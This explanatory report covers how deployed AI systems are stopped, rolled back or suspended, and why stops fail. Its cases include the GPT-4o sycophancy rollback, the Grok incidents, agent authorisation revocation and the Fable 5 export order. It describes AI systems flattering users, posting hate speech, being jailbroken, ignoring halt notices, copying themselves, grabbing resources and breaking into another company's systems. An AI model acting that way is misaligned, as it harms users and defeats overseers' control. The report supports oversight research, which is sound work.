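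Finally, a suspended service needs a fallback that can handle its workload. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to define fallbacks in advance, such as less capable systems or human operators for safety-critical customers, but these may still be far too small. If a chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day and its 20 backup staff can each handle 50, they can cover only a tenth of the work. A rehearsal on an ordinary day, with a small share of real traffic, would reveal the shortfall before anyone depended on the fallback.

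### OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had most of these tools in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by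 itself, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

Using ratings this way makes ChatGPT an adaptive system, even though its weights stayed fixed between updates. The update was the fifth major one OpenAI had made to GPT-4o in about a year.

Before release, OpenAI tested the update offline on prepared questions. The results generally looked good, but none of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the test results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

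The user trial was weak evidence because it measured whether people liked the answers, which is nearly the same thing the new reward measured. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test. The expert testers were less precise but more independent, so their doubts should have counted for more than their number would suggest.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

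The prompt change was a stopgap because it could instruct the model to flatter less but left in place the weights that training had pushed toward flattery. Only the rollback removed those weights. OpenAI published no measurement of how much the prompt change helped.

OpenAI then changed its launch rules:

- Problems with behaviour, including hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
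- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process, and spot checks by experts get more weight.
- Some updates will go through an opt-in "alpha" phase with users who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These were promises, and a rule that lets qualitative doubts block a launch works only if someone is willing to use it. But the rule addresses the actual mistake, and faster rollback machinery would have helped much less. The rollback ended about five days after the rollout began, so even an instant rollback would have shortened the episode by only about a fifth.

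### xAI's Grok in July 2025

The Grok incident began with an update to the code that feeds the Grok bot on X, which is separate from the language model. According to xAI's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly added old instructions to the bot's prompt. Over the next day Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler".

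xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible. It singled out one that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and two that told it to match the tone of a user's post and reply in an engaging, human way. If a thread already contained hate speech, the bot tended to reinforce it. No learning was necessary for this, since the offensive posts were already in the text that Grok was reading.

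The faulty code ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Neowin's *Musk disables Grok's text generation after 'anti-woke' chatbot praises Hitler* describes only a temporary loss of Grok's text capabilities on X. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system around it and published the new system prompt. xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July, and Grok was posting again by the time Engadget reported the apology.

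If xAI saw the replies before noon, it took at least three hours to suspend the bot after noticing the problem. It spent some of that time on diagnosis, but it could have turned off the replies without knowing which sentence was at fault. Under the cost rule in the previous section, the decision to suspend a bot that is publicly praising Hitler is easy, because losing automated replies on a social network for a few hours does users little harm.

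A smaller Grok incident shows how quickly a prompt can change when the cause is obvious. xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, and in February 2025 X users found in it an instruction to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes xAI's Igor Babuschkin as saying that the company reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out.

| Incident | What changed | Time until the first response | First response | Time to reverse the change |
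|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | A line in the system prompt | Not given | Removal of the line | "Immediately", according to xAI |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model version | About three days from the start of the rollout | New system prompt | About 24 hours for the full rollback |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions added by other code | 16 hours | Suspension of text replies on X | Not given, but replies were back within days |

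Editing an instruction is faster than replacing a model, since an instruction is a few lines of text and a large model has to be copied to many servers. But the operator first has to know which instruction to edit. In the July incident, the faulty lines came from a separate piece of code, and xAI had to find them before it could delete them. Operators should suspend the affected function during that search if the harm is serious. In both of the larger incidents, operators lost more time before acting than they could have saved with a faster edit.

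### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Stopping a chatbot mid-reply usually does no harm, but an agent may have work in progress on other companies' computers. Suppose a firm suspends an agent that books business travel after it has reserved a hotel room, queued a payment and asked a second agent to arrange a visa. Closing the program that runs the first agent does not cancel the reservation, the payment or the visa request.

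Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of a successful stop can mislead. A service may acknowledge a cancellation while the work continues. The local program may exit after handing its task to another machine. Revoking the agent's credentials, the digital tokens that let it use other services, may not stop the work either, because the agent may already have used its token to create another one or to authorise a job that never checks the token again. The hotel payment can therefore still go through even when all three signs are present.

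The proposed procedure starts with a permanent record that the task's permission has ended, so that it can't create new permissions. Each outside service then installs a fence, a rule that blocks further actions under the old permission. The services also account for everything already under way, including messages travelling between them. The operator can declare the task stopped only after these steps are complete. If a service can't confirm its part, the result stays "indeterminate", however long the operator waits.

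The procedure also protects work that somebody else has authorised. If the second agent also arranges visas for another department, it can continue that work under that department's permission. Shutting down everything the first agent had ever contacted would be simpler but would interrupt tasks unrelated to the alert.

Zhu and Wang tested this with a small suite of simulated cases. In three runs without fences, two of which relied on cancellation alone, an action the agent had already scheduled still went ahead. In runs with fences, the fences blocked it, including after a restart. This supports the logic of the procedure, but the tests didn't involve real banks or hotels, and an operator can't make an outside company install a fence.

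Pausing is also less reliable than it looks. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used software frameworks for building agents. Five can pause for a person's approval before a sensitive action, but in all five, the pause held back that action while letting another in the same step proceed. An agent could therefore send an email while a manager was still deciding whether to approve a different action, and refusing approval would not undo the email.

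Khan also found that some actions finished after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout. In some frameworks, resuming a paused task repeated the work done before the pause, which could charge a customer twice. The basic tests used small programs with no AI model, so they show that a fault exists but not how often it matters. When Khan ran real models on tasks chosen to expose the approval problem, actions got past the approval step in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, and the problem did not appear.

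Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate holds actions during a pause, discards rejected ones, refuses any from a cancelled task and recognises repeats. In the tests it blocked every failure Khan had measured and added about a millisecond to each change the agent made. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the gate, as it could with a tool that writes directly to a shared disk.

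Telling the agent to stop is a weaker measure because it relies on the model to obey, but an operator can test whether it does. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) gives an agent a routine health check to run on a server and inserts a halt notice after its first or second command. Any further command counts as a failure to stop. There is always work left at that point, so the agent has to leave the job unfinished to obey. A good score would be reassuring, but irreversible actions still need a gate.

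Once the agent has stopped, someone has to bring its unfinished work to a safe state, in which nothing further happens without a new decision and the completed steps make sense together. For the travel agent, staff could cancel the hotel room, or let the payment finish and keep the booking. Either would be better than a charge with no booking. Reaching a safe state is easier if the agent works in small steps, saves its progress after each one and records how to reverse it. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, so the operator can only follow them up. Zhu and Wang state explicitly that their procedure proves a task has lost its permission to act, not that its actions have been undone.

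Sometimes the operator wants to correct an agent and let it continue. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a serving system from the chipmaker NVIDIA that treats the corrected task as a new version. The system immediately blocks the old version from publishing anything and lets the new one reuse any finished computation that is still valid. When the researchers replayed recorded interruptions of coding agents, no outdated output got through. The system controls only what leaves the model server, so a hotel the agent had already contacted would still need to be told about the change.

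Switching a system off may come too late if people are slow to learn about the problem. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public documents to reconstruct how a typical frontier laboratory might oversee a coding agent, and questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast agents act. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 180 in that time. It therefore makes sense to put irreversible actions behind a gate from the start, one that actually blocks them until they are approved, and to rely on the off-switch for the rest.

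### Released weights

None of these measures works well once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can keep a copy and run it on their own hardware, where the developer can't limit its users, filter its outputs or turn it off. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The developer can take down its own download page and release a corrected version, but users don't have to switch to it.

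When people use the model through a hosting company, that company can still close accounts, cap usage and filter outputs from outside the model. Safeguards built into the weights are less durable because, as Ansari notes, further training can remove them. A model running on a private computer has no shared monitoring, so its original developer may never learn that it is causing harm.

A leak has the same effect as a deliberate release. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep control over access to their models and to take particular care when a partner company holds a copy of the weights.

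## How can stopping a system fail or cause harm?

Even a developer that still controls its model can make a problem worse by trying to stop it. The best-documented example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which spread a fault across its servers by removing new code during a failure. Knight's system was conventional trading software, not AI, so the case is not evidence of how AI models behave. But AI services also run on many servers and change versions often, so their operators could make the same mistake.

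### Knight Capital's rollback

In the summer of 2012, Knight Capital was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its order router sent customers' orders on to exchanges, often as several smaller orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) document *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure that followed to the reuse of a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to orders. The flag in Knight's new code had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and never tested the function again.

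A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, flagged orders reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept sending out orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

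Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", all before the market opened at 9:30. The emails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

While engineers looked for the cause, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was an understandable guess, since the new code was the obvious change. But those servers still had Power Peg on them and were still receiving flagged orders, so they began to fail in the same way as the eighth. The engineers had restored the old code but not the conditions it used to run under. An operator who brings back an earlier model without its old prompt and memory takes the same risk. Trying the rollback on one server first would expose many such mismatches.

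Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the bad orders whatever their cause. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened, but their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to know them already. The account had a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to any system that could block an order. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so it could probably have built one for the router. The firm agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

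Rehearsing a recovery can also cause harm. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster test with artificial data, and one of its desks was still using that data to quote prices when real trading began on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Switching off sepsis alerts

In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported too many of them. The model is an AI tool that warns hospital staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The pause came three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

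In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the hospitals three weeks before and three weeks after their first COVID-19 cases. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but these figures can't show that the alerts were wrong. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and the study did not measure the model's accuracy. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Rolling back the model would not have helped, because the patients had changed.

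An earlier study of the model at Michigan, using data from 2018 and 2019, gives some idea of what the hospital lost by pausing the alerts. The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and the model missed 67% of those, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). When the model raised an alert, the chance that the patient had sepsis was 12%, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At those rates, pausing the alerts for 1,000 hospitalisations would remove about 22 correct alerts and about 160 false ones. Staff would already have suspected sepsis in some of the 22 cases.

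That makes the pause look reasonable, although the rates may have been different during the pandemic. The fallback is harder to judge because Wong and colleagues do not mention a replacement for the alerts. Presumably, nurses and doctors had to notice sepsis without the tool during the first wave of COVID-19. Raising the alert threshold might have been a milder option, but it would also have missed more cases.

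Pausing a system could lead to more deaths if care is worse without it. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found that patients had a 19% lower risk of death where an alert system was in place. If 14% of patients would die without alerts and the alerts caused the whole reduction, switching them off would lead to between two and three more deaths per 100 patients. The true effect may be smaller, since hospitals that introduce alerts may improve their sepsis care in other ways at the same time.

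A stop can also take away more than intended. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. As the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026), Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It finished restoring access on 1 July.

Stopping physical equipment abruptly can be dangerous. In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat and pressure under control, and suddenly cutting the power may cause the hazardous release that operators want to prevent, so they shut the plant down in a fixed order. If an AI system controlled the plant, suspending the AI would have to trigger a planned handover to the operators.

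### A frozen filter goes stale

When a freeze stops a fraud detector or spam filter from learning, users at first keep the service they had the day before, and the harm comes later. Fraudsters can keep trying new methods until one gets through, and that method will keep working while the freeze lasts.

Sometimes a freeze is still necessary. Suppose spammers have created thousands of accounts that mark junk mail as legitimate, and the filter is learning from those reports. Freezing it prevents further damage, but also lets the spammers tailor their messages to a filter that no longer changes.

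A medical model can become less accurate over time even when no one is trying to defeat it. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis predictor trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and then applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 of the later patients, of whom 11 would be expected to develop sepsis, the old model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than in its own period. This is a modest decline over seven or more years, so freezing such a model for a month would probably do little harm unless something like a pandemic intervened.

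A fraud detector is likely to decline much faster, because fraudsters benefit from every weakness they find. Suppose a detector faces 10,000 fraud attempts a week and catches 90% of them when its developer freezes it. Each week, a tenth of the fraudsters still using old methods switch to a new one, which the detector catches only 20% of the time. After four weeks, about 66% of attempts use the old methods, and the detector catches 0.66 × 90% + 0.34 × 20%, or about 66% of all attempts. It then misses about 3,400 attempts a week instead of 1,000, and after eight weeks it misses about half.

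The cost rule for suspending a service assumed a constant hourly cost, so the length of the investigation made no difference. Here the cost grows every week, so a learning freeze that is sensible for two days may be a mistake after two months. Whoever orders a freeze should set a review date. During the freeze, staff can add simple rules by hand to block the new methods, and engineers can train a replacement on recent cases that people have checked.

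### Stopping one part of an agent

An AI agent consists of a model, which produces instructions, and a program, which carries them out using tools and other services. These often run on different companies' servers. Perez lists six points at which someone could interrupt such a system, and at each of them something can carry on:

| Point of interruption | What can carry on |
|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions it has already issued |
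| The agent's access to a tool | The program, which may try again or find another tool |
| The server that runs the program | The program, if somebody or something starts it elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | The program, with its earlier requests still in progress |
| The supply of processors | Processors the operator already has |
| The electricity supply | Effects on other systems, possibly with damaged logs |

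When several agents work together, operators can also interrupt them by cutting off the channel they use to communicate. But operators cannot use this or any other interruption point without knowing what is running. If a company's agent has started three copies of itself on rented servers, shutting down the original leaves the copies running, and the company may not find them unless it keeps an inventory of everything its agents start.

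Services that depend on a suspended system can also cause trouble. Suppose a supermarket suspends a model that forecasts demand, but its ordering software keeps using the last forecast it received. If that forecast was wrong, the software will repeat the error every night. The supermarket has to mark the forecast as expired and give the ordering software something else to use.

Two of Perez's six scenarios of failed stops involve harm that continues after an agent is halted. In one, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Halting it prevents further sales, but the completed trades are slow and expensive to reverse. In the other, an agent that controls electricity diverts power to its own computation and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. The plants take days to recover after the agent is stopped,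 and people have no other supply. This scenario is hypothetical, but Israel does depend on desalination, and in September 2026 a bacterial bloom shut down most of its capacity.

Perez would address the first problem by delaying when actions become irreversible. A bank could hold certain transfers before settling them, and a computer system could keep deleted files recoverable for a while. These delays would give people time to intervene but also slow legitimate work, so Perez would limit them to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait and make exceptions where delay is dangerous.

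### Stops that nobody uses

An emergency stop can work and still not prevent harm because nobody uses it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. People walked past for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked emergency button. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The transit authority later ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. The campaign cost little, but two accidents are too few to prove that it worked.

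Trained people also hesitate to stop. In another of Perez's scenarios, a pilot continues an unstable landing approach although the rules require the pilot to go around. Only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Telling an AI company's staff to stop "when necessary" is therefore unlikely to be enough, since they usually get less practice at emergencies than pilots do.

The remaining three scenarios are about people who can't act or don't know that they should. A child sees an oven overheating under an agent's control but has no account to turn it off with. An office assistant drifts beyond its task through steps that each look reasonable. A system pursuing its own objective gets past a safeguard on a dangerous capability, and the evidence that would justify stopping it becomes harder to find as the danger grows. Capable agents have already acted against limits people placed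 on them, so Perez argues that a stop should rely on controls the agent cannot alter.

The drifting assistant may be the easiest of the three to handle. Perez cites a test in which a monitor of action sequences detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. For the oven, Perez would require a physical control that anyone present can use without a password.

A stop that is easy to use is also easy to misuse. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers, which were supposed to bring the plant to a safe state. A remote command that can suspend a service for millions of people needs strict checks on who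 sends it, whereas a button on an oven can be open to everyone because it affects only that oven.

### Why companies hesitate

Customers build products and working routines around a model, so suspending it may break all of them at once. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people may discover a dangerous use long after release, when many other systems already depend on the model. A developer that suspends the model then faces lost revenue, legal claims and damage to its reputation, and may permanently lose customers to competitors that keep their own models running.

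Competition can keep a faulty service running even when every company would prefer to stop. Suppose two companies sell models with the same fault, and each day of running with it costs a company $600,000 in expected claims and lost reputation. A company that suspends alone loses $1 million a day, and its rival gains $700,000 of that business. If both suspend, each loses only $300,000 because most customers wait. The daily results for one company are:

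| | Rival keeps running | Rival suspends |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps running | −$600,000 | +$100,000 |
| Company suspends | −$1,000,000 | −$300,000 |

The company is $400,000 better off if it keeps running, whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore keep running and lose $600,000 each, twice what each would lose if both suspended. The table also leaves out most of the harm to users.

The numbers are invented, but at least one developer explicitly accounts for competitors in its policy. According to Perez, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, covers three scenarios for the state of the competition and commits the company to delaying development and deployment as needed in only two of them.

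O'Brien and colleagues recommend an industry-wide approach, which could remove the advantage of being the last to stop. They want developers, regulators and standards bodies to share information about threats, set up secure communication channels and manage the incentives for responding to incidents. But it is difficult to get companies to take part when it costs them money. Perez quotes a participant in the voluntary campaign against Conficker, a computer worm that spread from 2008, who said the group couldn't force its members to do anything because "they'd quit".

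Contracts are a more immediate remedy. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree with customers beforehand that the developer may restrict or suspend a model. This should reduce the legal risk and encourage customers to prepare for interruptions, though it won't recover lost sales.

Financial incentives are only part of the explanation. Knight was losing about $10 million of its own money a minute, which gave it a strong reason to disconnect, but its staff had no instructions for doing so. A company that wants its engineers to act quickly has to give them such instructions and assure them that it won't penalize them for an honest false alarm.

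Customers also need to prepare for shutdowns. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum level of service when an AI system goes down, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Keeping backup staff and equipment mostly idle in ordinary times would cost money, but it would make a suspension less harmful and so easier to order. California's S.B. 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure.

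## Who can order a deployed system to stop?

Usually only the company that runs an AI system can stop it quickly. Governments have some powers to order a stop, but most come from laws written for other purposes. In June 2026 the US government used one such law, on export controls, against two of Anthropic's models. The dispute that followed was about who has the authority to stop a model and how much evidence they need.

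### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Neither version was learning from its users, so the suspension applied to a locked system.

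That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were stress-testing Fable 5 (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). They used a series of prompts and got it to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards were supposed to restrict. Nolan (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies had contacted the government by Friday morning, according to The Decoder.

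Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said that hours of talks on Friday had failed. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The Decoder instead reports that the 90-minute deadline came with the written order, which arrived at about 5:20 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

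The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A company that already knew its users' nationalities could have kept serving Americans.

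Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June it told Anthropic that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, as Bove also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

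### How strong was the evidence?

The government never published its reasons, so this account of them relies on officials' remarks and press reports. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards). Tom's Hardware reports that he also denied any link to the company's earlier clashes with the government. Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) claimed that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously. Nolan also mentions reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access.

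The worry seemed reasonable at first. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If a few prompts had given the public those abilities, there would have been good reason to act within hours.

Anthropic denies that they did. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

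The cost rule for suspensions counts only the harm a suspension would prevent. If an attacker can get the same help from Haiku 4.5, withdrawing Fable 5 prevents almost no harm. So the comparison is the right one to make, but Anthropic ran it itself, had an obvious interest in the result, and covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. To find out whether the technique was dangerous, someone would have to try it on harder attacks that weaker models can't carry out. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability to carry out such attacks.

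Two outside critics largely agree with Anthropic about the evidence. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate and said that defenders routinely use this kind of prompting. Thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* says the supposed jailbreak was the instruction "fix this code". It also argues that the White House needs the power to take a model offline and deserves some deference in an emergency, and that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down.

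That seems about right to me on the public evidence. A suspension of a day or two while someone ran the same prompts on other models is easy to defend, but it is much harder to see why it had to last more than two weeks.

Anthropic spent part of that time training a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The 99% figure is little evidence of how well the classifier blocks other techniques, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

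Testers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the suspension. Their verdict would be more persuasive if CAISI had published it.

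The dispute also showed that nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a stop. Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could discover it

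A prompt as simple as "fix this code" would probably score high for ease and discoverability. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the prompt would score close to zero for what it adds to existing tools. Whether to suspend a model would then depend on how to combine the scores, which the proposal left open.

### Using an export rule as an off-switch

The order was an "is-informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The Commerce Department often sends such letters to chip makers about customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The government did not publish the letter, so for four days Anthropic's customers could not read the order that had cut off their service. Bloomberg printed the text on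 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*.

Commerce cited two legal grounds: a statute that lets it set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order nonetheless covered every foreign national, regardless of country or occupation, and Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it was concerned about.

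A more basic question is whether answering a prompt counts as an export. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or code. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have it.

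The best argument for the government involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. A foreign laboratory could copy some of Fable 5's abilities this way without seeing the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that the same rules exclude compiled software from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. That is a fairly good reply, though distillation may be easier to do at scale than reverse engineering.

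Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later. Members of Congress had already written to Commerce on 18 June, objecting that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export controls and raised important questions for American AI companies in general (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

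### What a working stop requires

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez breaks the power to stop a system into four elements, and the Fable 5 case shows why all of them matter:

- **Technical means:** what someone can interrupt, where and how quickly. Anthropic could cut off access to its models within hours, but not by nationality.
- **Authority:** who may order the stop, and over whose objection. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in a statute.
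- **Triggering evidence:** what is enough to justify acting. The two sides disagreed about whether a bypass that added little to existing tools was enough.
- **Standing:** whose knowledge counts. Amazon's researchers, Anthropic, outside experts and CAISI all had relevant information, and no rule said whose assessment should decide.

Different organisations may hold these elements. In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It could protect its own servers but had no control over the agents. OpenAI did have that control, but it did not trace the intrusion to its agents until four days later.

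### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop the method and 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, Perez had 1,213 left:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
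| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off worked | 32 |

Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of cases. In the rest, an institution usually stopped it, and an automatic switch seldom did. The institution can be a company, as when Microsoft withdrew Tay, or an agency, as when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021.

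In the 80% figure, a withdrawal after the harm is complete does not count as a stop. In 2016 a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and kept patrolling. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. The database also consists mostly of failures, so a system that somebody stopped before it did any damage is less likely to appear in it. The figure therefore describes reported incidents and can't be used to estimate how often people stop dangerous systems in general.

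Perez then asked what had been missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had set one up. Perez classifies the missing element as legal in 506 of those 632 (80%), meaning that the technology existed but nobody had the authority to require its use. The missing element was legal in only 20% of cases involving physical harm and 14% of cases involving systems that act with little supervision. The systems with little supervision mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them in time.

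Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, first classified every incident without seeing each other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements with rules fixed before that stage began, and judged the hardest cases personally. The models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed the classification in five.

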